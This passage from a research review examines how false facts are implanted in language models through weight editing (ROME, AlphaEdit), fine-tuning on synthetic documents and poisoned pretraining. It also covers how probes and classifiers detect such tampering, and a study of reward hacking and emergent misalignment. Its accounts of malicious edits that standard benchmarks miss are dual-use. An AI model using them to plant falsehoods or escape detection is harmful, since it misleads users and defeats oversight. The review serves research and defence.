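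Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge, but the heads may instead be copying the old answer from the added text. A tester could check by adding a summary of Melbourne instead of one of Canberra. If the edited model then says "Melbourne", the heads are copying. If only the Canberra summary displaces "Sydney", the model still has stored knowledge that favours Canberra.

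The objection is therefore serious, but it can't explain all of Gu and colleagues' result. The test used the same options for all three editors, including both the new answer and the old one, and AlphaEdit's edits mostly survived. Failing the test shows that the edit didn't replace the old answer, but not whether the edit is weak or missing. The failure still matters for predicting what the model will do in a long task, since most long tasks will mention something connected with the old answer.

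### Describing the subject first

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, have the model supply the connected information itself. Their contextual probe gives the old and new answers as options and has the model discuss the subject before choosing. They also ask plain questions and tell the model to think step by step. They count a reply as self-refuting if it asserts the new answer, then explicitly denies it and doesn't return to it. For example, one edited model answered that cricket began in Australia, then explained that it was really invented in England.

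On two-step questions, 29.4 per cent of AlphaEdit's successful edits to Llama-3.1-8B led to a self-refutation, as did 24.2 per cent of MEMIT's. An edit counts towards these figures if any one of several replies refutes it, so the rate for a single reply is lower. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported the same behaviour in ordinary conversation. Edited models gave the new answer, denied it and went back to the old one, and in 22 per cent of samples they denied the new answer without settling on either answer.

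Li and colleagues also forced unedited models to begin their replies by stating the false answer. Qwen2.5-7B went on to refute it in up to 95.6 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues treat this as an ideal edit, with perfect recall and no damage to the weights, and conclude that inserting isolated facts is bound to fail. But forcing the opening words did not change what the model knew, and a model that still knows the truth ought to correct a false statement at the start of its reply. The comparison is more favourable to real edits than they allow. After editing with AlphaEdit, the same model refuted the false answer in about 31 per cent of cases on two-step questions, so the edits had changed more than the opening words.

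When the researchers added a news story explaining how the fact had changed, the forced model refuted the false answer in only 6.6 per cent of cases. In the Canberra example, the story might report that the government moved to Sydney last year. Such a story supplies the history that Hase and colleagues said was missing, and the new capital no longer conflicts with the model's other information about the old one.

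### Ripple effects and multi-step questions

A fact that a model has really taken in should affect its answers to other questions. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and Roi Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that editing methods generally did poorly at producing them. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues had introduced a related test, MQuAKE, whose questions chain two to four facts, at least one of them edited. If a model has been edited to say that Sydney is Australia's capital, the question "In which state is Australia's capital?" has two steps, from Australia to Sydney and from Sydney to New South Wales. Questions like this mostly avoid the problem of alternative histories, because Sydney is in New South Wales however it became the capital.

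Editors from ROME's family still do badly on multi-step questions. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, an older model, answered 61.5 per cent of single-step questions correctly after ROME edits, but only 12.5 per cent of multi-step ones. It calls the results "orphaned facts" that the model can recall but not reason with. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROME installed every edited fact in Llama-3-8B, but accuracy on multi-step questions rose only from 15.6 to 21.0 per cent.

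The second result is less damning than it looks, because the failure could come mostly from the other facts in the chain, which the model may never have known or which the edit may have damaged. The edited model got only 59.4 per cent of the individual steps right, including steps that involved no edit. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, a model that combined them perfectly would answer about 24 per cent of these two-, three- and four-step questions correctly. A better test would use only chains whose other steps the edited model answers correctly.

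Part of the trouble is where the edit sits. ROME changes one middle layer, and the edit works when that layer receives the subject's key. If a question describes Australia without naming it, the model may identify the country only in a layer after the edited one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls this "hopping too late". Writing the fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, roughly doubling it, though two thirds of the answers were still wrong.

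Methods that train on more than the bare fact do far better. Li and colleagues' own method, CODE, has a frozen copy of the model reason with the explanatory news story in its context, then trains the edited model to reason the same way without the story. CaKE, an earlier method, trains on additional multi-step examples.

| Model and method | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) | Four steps (%) | Self-refutation (%) |
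|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 | 29.4–37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CaKE | 69.3 | 61.0 | 72.5 | 13.9–15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CODE | 67.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 6.5–11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 31.3 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 30.8–44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CaKE | 87.8 | 80.5 | 87.5 | 28.6–45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CODE | 75.3 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 4.4–5.8 |

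CaKE's results on Qwen show why one kind of test isn't enough. The edited model answered over 80 per cent of multi-step questions correctly, but it refuted its edited facts about as often as it did when edited with AlphaEdit. CaKE trains on multi-step examples, so multi-step questions aren't an independent test of it, and the contextual probe is the better test. CODE did well on both tests. When asked why the new fact held, its edited models also gave the intended reason for 66 to 87 per cent of successful edits to fictional facts. The models are small, and the same researchers produced the training stories and the tests, but the result suggests that a weight edit need not be shallow if the training also covers the fact's background.

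### Edits meant to mislead

Two benchmarks test edits that insert deliberately false or harmful claims. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares falsehoods about everyday matters with falsehoods in specialist fields such as geology. After a ROME edit, Llama-3-8B gave the everyday falsehood in answer to 90 per cent of direct questions, 70 per cent of reworded questions and 72 per cent of questions that used another name for the subject. For specialist falsehoods, the rates were 52, 47 and 29 per cent. On one version of Mistral-7B, the direct rates were almost the same (85 per cent for everyday falsehoods and 83 for specialist ones), but the rates with another name were 55 and 17 per cent. Specialist falsehoods seem to depend more on the wording of the edit. However, using another name for the subject is an easy test, and none of these questions shows whether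 the model reasons with the falsehood.

Mao and colleagues found that edits describing real changes, such as a new head of state, carried over to multi-step questions better than edits describing invented ones. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on these questions was 45.6 per cent for real changes and 21.0 per cent for invented ones. They suggest that models accept plausible updates more readily. Li and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation. Unedited Llama-3.1-8B already answered 52.3 per cent of the two-step questions about real changes correctly, probably because its training text included the news.

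When Mao and colleagues challenged maliciously edited answers over several turns, some models kept to them and others wavered. This resembles the social-pressure experiments, except that the challenges push towards the correct answer, and the results are ambiguous in the same way. A model that returns to "Canberra" may have recovered its stored knowledge or may just be giving in, and only a comparison with challenges that push towards a third city would distinguish the two.

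Editing a single fact has little effect on a model's general ability. Chen and colleagues found that after one ROME edit inserted a falsehood, Llama-3-8B's score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 62.4 to 61.1 per cent, and its scores on mathematics and inference barely changed. An owner who ran only standard benchmarks would not notice the edit.

More specific tests do find damage. Mao and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B preserved only 41.7 per cent of its answers about unrelated facts after ROME edits. Chen and colleagues used edits to insert single sentences expressing a gender stereotype, then measured how often the model gave a stereotyped answer when the correct answer was "unknown". The rate rose from 63.8 to 86.4 per cent for questions about gender and from 29.6 to 51.1 per cent for questions about race. They interpret this as a general loss of fairness. But each edit had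 replaced "unknown" with a definite answer, so some of the rise may come from the model learning to avoid "unknown" rather than learning a prejudice. Inserting a harmless sentence of the same form, also in place of "unknown", would show how much of the rise is due to the stereotype.

Someone who suspects an edit can examine the model's weights as well as its answers. ROME changes one matrix by adding a multiple of the same row to every row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer. Mao and colleagues trained a classifier on outputs and activations that recognised ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy, but it did poorly on editing methods missing from its training examples. They also found such edits hard to undo without a copy of the original weights.

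## Fine-tuning on false documents

In Li and colleagues' tests, the most effective editing methods trained the model on more than the bare fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses far more text. A developer describes a world where the false fact is true, has a language model write thousands of documents set in that world, and trains the target model to predict their text, much as in its original training. If the false fact is that Sydney is Australia's capital, the documents might include a visitor's guide to parliament, a report on civil servants' rents and a school quiz.

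Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two others by implanting 24 false facts, spanning four levels of plausibility, in Llama 3.3 70B one at a time.

| Level | Example | What the fact contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports in the training data, but not basic knowledge |
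| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The first method, prompting, is a form of fake context. Another model wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For the second method, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit, which rewrites individual associations in the weights. For the third, they trained the model on 40,000 false documents, each with a tag at the top, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tags and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

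### Whether the model uses the falsehood

One of the false facts was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the real temperature is about 350°F. A model could learn to repeat that number without using it, so Slocum and colleagues tested it in three less direct ways. They gave the model tasks that depend on the temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

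Both the prompted models and those trained on documents used most of the falsehoods in all three kinds of test, though they did worse on the egregious ones. Some falsehoods also affected answers on distantly related subjects. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the trained models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, often installing one consequence of a fact without the others.

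High scores for the most recent events partly reflect a high baseline. The researchers had picked surprising true events, so the unedited model already rated the false versions, in which those events never happened, as likely.

Slocum and colleagues also tested why documents spread a falsehood so well. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. More variety made little difference to scores on direct questions but greatly improved scores on consequences and estimates. This is probably because a model can learn to predict thousands of paraphrases from one association between cakes and 450°F, but to predict recipes, oven manuals and safety reports, it has to use the temperature in predicting many kinds of text. An edit that only makes one subject return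 one new value doesn't train the model to do this.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, an editor designed for short facts. A claim such as the result of a referendum needs some context to make sense by itself, and the extra words blur the activations that AlphaEdit uses to identify the subject. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't help. The result shows that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting a whole story, but it is weaker evidence about how well AlphaEdit changes a simple fact, such as a country's capital.

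Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested false capitals by training models on repeated statements instead of varied documents. Their training text included 1,000 statements per country of the form "The capital of France is Berlin". A matched control used the same text with the true capitals. They tested the answer directly by checking which of the two capitals the model assigned a higher probability. They tested its use with a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, based only on the model's answers to seven questions. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four named cities. In four of the seven questions, the named cities include either the true capital or the false one, but not both. The rule can pick the false capital over the true one only if at least three of those four answers point to it, or two with a favourable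 tie-break.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly (%) | False capital picked in game, true → false training (%) | True capital picked in game, true → false training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
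| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

Qwen3.5-9B almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, yet its answers led to the true capital in 96.1 per cent of games. If the control model almost never preferred the false capital, the answer-belief gap is about 0.97, close to the maximum. The rule for scoring games tolerates a wrong answer, so it hides some of the change. The smallest Qwen model favoured the false capital 100 per cent of the time on the direct test, but 42.4 per cent of the time on single questions that separate the two capitals. The control models favoured the false capital 27 to 29 per cent of the time on those questions.

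A correct direct answer was also poor evidence that the training had done no harm. After training on half as many false statements, the smallest Qwen model still ranked the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training switched the choice from the true capital to the false one. The true capital's average lead in these cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log probability per token, so the model was close to switching on the direct question too. When Tian and Rizoiu later trained models on the true facts, the direct answers recovered but the decisions didn't, so asking the original question again is not a reliable way to check a repair.

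### Whether it survives a challenge

Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly models held the implanted facts. In one test, they warned the models that their recent training had included something false and told them to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked the models to find the errors in a passage that supported the false fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns, pointing out the contradictions it caused.

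Most facts implanted with documents survived these tests, although some of the egregious ones didn't. The warning lowered belief only slightly. In the debates, the trained models often tried to convince their opponent, citing details from the invented world. Facts implanted by prompting or AlphaEdit held up much worse. Because the prompted models abandoned the implanted facts, Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting had never changed the models' underlying belief.

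That conclusion is right about stored knowledge, which a prompt can't alter, but it is less certain about what the model believes during the conversation. A prompted model reads that cakes bake at 450°F, then reads a warning to doubt what it was taught, and it can follow the warning by ignoring the earlier text. It might have believed that text until the warning arrived. A model trained on false documents has no passage in the prompt to ignore. The test result therefore depends on where the falsehood is stored as well as on how firmly the model believes it.

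Models also give up correct positions under this kind of pressure. In Tang and colleagues' conversations, recent models often did so within five turns. A model that still asserts an implanted falsehood after four turns of good arguments may be holding to it more firmly than it would to many true facts. The fairest comparison would put the same model through equally skilful debates about facts it learned in ordinary training.

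Some models appeared to believe a false claim in one test but not in another. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

More time to think made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false facts and had it think for up to 30 steps, for a simulated working day, or for a fixed number of tokens. They told it to question the reliability of its knowledge and look for contradictions. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims during their reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on plausible ones.

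The longest reasoning in these tests was about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. The researchers suggest that training may not have taught models to question beliefs they hold firmly. A model trained to do so might do better.

In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted facts as much as smaller ones or more. The researchers couldn't train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on plain documents, so they used invented chats instead. These models accepted the falsehoods very readily, especially the largest one. Teaching a model about synthetic document fine-tuning beforehand had no effect.

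### Standard and adversarial probes

A truth probe could show whether a model that defends a falsehood still represents it as false. Slocum and colleagues first fitted a standard probe to the edited model's activations for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to each implanted falsehood and its true counterpart, and counted the implant as successful only if the probe got both wrong. In the cake example, the probe had to classify "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

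By this measure, prompting and fine-tuning on documents both succeeded with most facts except the egregious ones. The probe classified the prompted falsehoods as true, although the same kind of model abandoned them when challenged. This may be because a probe fitted on ordinary questions can follow whatever answer the context calls for, as Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day experiment suggests. Or the prompt may have changed the model's belief until something contradicted it. Either way, a standard probe can't distinguish a claim in the prompt from a fact in the weights.

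The researchers then built adversarial probes to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects with nothing implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Unlike the standard probe, which was trained only on ordinary truths and falsehoods, an adversarial probe was also trained on implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so it could use anything they had in common. The implanted truths kept it from just learning to recognise material from synthetic documents.

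These probes detected most of the falsehoods. Those they missed were all highly plausible and had all been implanted with documents. They included every event from after the training data ended and three of the five from before. For those facts, the probes found no single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. When the researchers left out the implanted truths, the probes detected more of the earlier events, but still missed some of them and all the later ones.

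Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may represent a falsehood differently from a truth and still believe it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can interpret, to see what one adversarial probe relied on. Some of the features it used responded to hypothetical scenarios, and others to how normal or conventional a text was. The false documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected the implanted claims because the documents presented them as surprising. The features for hypothetical scenarios are stronger evidence against belief, since a model that treats a claim as hypothetical might not fully believe it.

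Training on a narrow subject also leaves traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to truth. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied these traces in models trained on five false facts, including false tips for baking cakes. Slocum and colleagues also found them when they subtracted a small model's average activations before training from its average activations after training. They measured both on web text unrelated to the implanted fact, yet the difference still revealed the subject of the false documents.

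They also told models that recent training had taught them something and asked what it was. The models named the implanted subject about equally often whether the information was described as true or false. The subject had evidently become more prominent, but that doesn't show whether the models believed the claim. The prominence is still useful for detecting tampering, because asking a model for any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted fact.

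### Belief or role

Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether fine-tuning on false documents has given a model a false belief is as hard as checking whether it holds any other belief. The model might instead have learned to play a character who believes the documents.

Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, only the egregious falsehoods took hold less well. The models could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy when asked, but they learned the falsehoods anyway. The researchers then trained models on chats that included an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. Without the instruction, these models no longer gave the false answers. It seems that models learn to pretend when the training chats tell them to, but that labelled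 false documents still change what they say in their own voice.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, also found that labels only partly limit what a model learns. They trained ten models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on short reactions to everyday events. Each set reflected one belief about the self, such as being incapable, but almost never stated it. The models then chose replies expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of question absent from their training. Presenting the same sentences as another person's thoughts or as worksheet examples reduced the effect by no more than half.

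The experiment also shows that training can change a model's answer without removing its knowledge, so a tester would be wrong to count every "I don't know" as lost knowledge. On factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared different ways of making a model take on a character, including prompts and several kinds of training. They also included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. To compare truth-probe scores between models, they rescaled each score s as

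(s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false),

where m_false and m_true are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements. On this scale, ordinary falsehoods average 0 and truths average 1. The "lift" is how far an intervention raises the score of the falsehoods it promotes.

They also tested behaviour in two ways. In the first, they wrote a false claim as the model's own answer, then followed it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

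| Training | Probe lift | Claim defended (%) | Claim used in reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the voice of a historical figure | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The first row comes from fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character. The model then sounded very much like Darwin or Aristotle, but gave up most of their outdated beliefs at the first challenge. The deeper method trained the model on a written description of the character's values and on the character's reflections about itself. Its effects on behaviour were close to those of emergent misalignment, but it changed the probe scores less.

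The probe lifts weren't all measured on the same claims. The first two rows use claims people once believed, such as that light travels through an ether. The lift for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, whose scores changed most. Scores for neutral falsehoods hardly changed. The defence and reasoning rates in that row cover all the categories. So emergent misalignment greatly changed how the model represented a particular range of claims, but the table doesn't show that it would have changed a belief about the ether more than character training did.

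How often a model defends a false statement when challenged also depends on how readily it backs down, so comparing that rate with its rate for true statements gives better evidence about belief than the raw rate does. The misaligned model defended 56 per cent of the falsehoods attributed to it but only 35 per cent of the true statements. The model trained on historical answers defended 64.9 per cent of the truths its character would have accepted but only 14.2 per cent of the character's false beliefs.

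Training can also rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model. The choice of probe didn't matter much for emergent misalignment, where the original probe gave an equal or larger lift. It mattered more for character training, where only the refitted probe gave lower scores after training to modern truths that the character would have rejected. The model's behaviour supports the refitted probe, because the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training.

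Probe scores only loosely matched behaviour on individual claims. Models defended about 27 per cent of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation above average and 7 per cent of those one standard deviation below. A tester who relied on either measure alone would often misjudge a particular claim. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't train on false documents, so their results can't show where that method would fall on the same scale.

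### False facts in continued pretraining

Developers often update a model by training it further on new text, some of which will be false. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied the effect on four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They wrote true and false versions of 52 facts in many styles, from news reports to forum posts, and varied the share of false versions. With 10 per cent false, the models came to prefer the false answer in 5 to 9 per cent of cases. The rate rose to between 27 and 33 per cent with 50 per cent false, and exceeded 55 per cent with 90 per cent or more false, reaching about 64 per cent in the largest model.

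The text in this experiment was only about the 52 facts, so these percentages don't correspond to shares of an ordinary training set. Ten per cent false means nine true statements for every false one about the same subject. In a real update, a false claim about an obscure subject might appear with no true statements to contradict it.

As the share of false statements rose, wrong answers replaced right ones while the share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same. Churina and colleagues conclude that the training replaced facts instead of making the models unsure. A model's preferences would stay the same for many training steps and then shift abruptly. They shifted more on well-known, concrete facts, such as which animal runs fastest, than on specialised ones.

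That last result may be compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that falsehoods contradicting basic knowledge gave them the most trouble, because a well-known fact can still have a plausible false alternative. They found that the probability an unedited model gave to the false answer predicted success fairly well, explaining around 60 per cent of the variation on most measures. A tiger is a fast animal, so "tiger" may be easier to teach as a false answer than a new law of gravity.

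Churina and colleagues define a belief as a preference between two answers, which is closer to a stated answer than to belief as other tests measure it. Tian and Rizoiu's results on capitals show that such a preference can reveal little about a decision. Some evidence suggests that the training affected more than this preference, since scores on commonsense reasoning fell. However, the false answers carried over only imperfectly to other languages.

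They also copied activations from the clean model into the poisoned one at the end of the question, which restored the correct preference in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. This worked best in the late layers, where the clean model has largely formed its answer. The copied activations may simply have supplied that answer, so the result doesn't show that the poisoned model still had the fact.

Standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this kind of damage. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 percentage points lower than the original model on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than the model Tian and Rizoiu trained on true capitals, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the false content.

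Tian and Rizoiu also trained Qwen3.5 on real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, but police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The posts supplied 100 passages, under 2 per cent of the training text. The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings without mentioning the claim.

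In 15 of 36 answers, the trained models claimed that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. They often made this claim without giving the inflated number. In a further experiment, the misleading wording about arrests was enough to produce the claim even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. A tester who asked only how many people police had arrested could therefore miss that the model had kept the arson claim.

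### How an implanted belief affects later training

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a belief that passes tests of depth also shapes what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. Models that learn to do this in training can become misaligned in other ways. Earlier work had found that a training prompt describing the cheating as acceptable largely prevents this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether fine-tuning a model on false documents beforehand could have the same effect.

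They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. That is about ten times the text Slocum and colleagues used for each fact. By behavioural tests, the training implanted the belief. The model spoke well of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debates, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

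The researchers then trained the model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. If the belief had worked like the prompt, the model should have learned to cheat without becoming more broadly misaligned.

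In another case, documents affected what a model learned later. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents they had written, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, this model used that kind of moral reasoning much more often. Learning to cheat had no such effect on the original model. They suggest that the documents could create a new association but couldn't override the existing one between cheating and bad character, which the model had probably learned from far more text.

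This experiment doesn't cleanly test whether the model believed the documents. They addressed whether a kind of behaviour is acceptable, which is partly a value judgement, and a model could accept their message and still associate cheating with misconduct. The documents had also made the model somewhat more misaligned on one test before it learned to cheat. The experiment used only one model and one set of coding problems. Still, the two sets of documents changed the model's answers equally convincingly but had very different effects on what it learned next. Its answers beforehand gave no reason to expect that difference.
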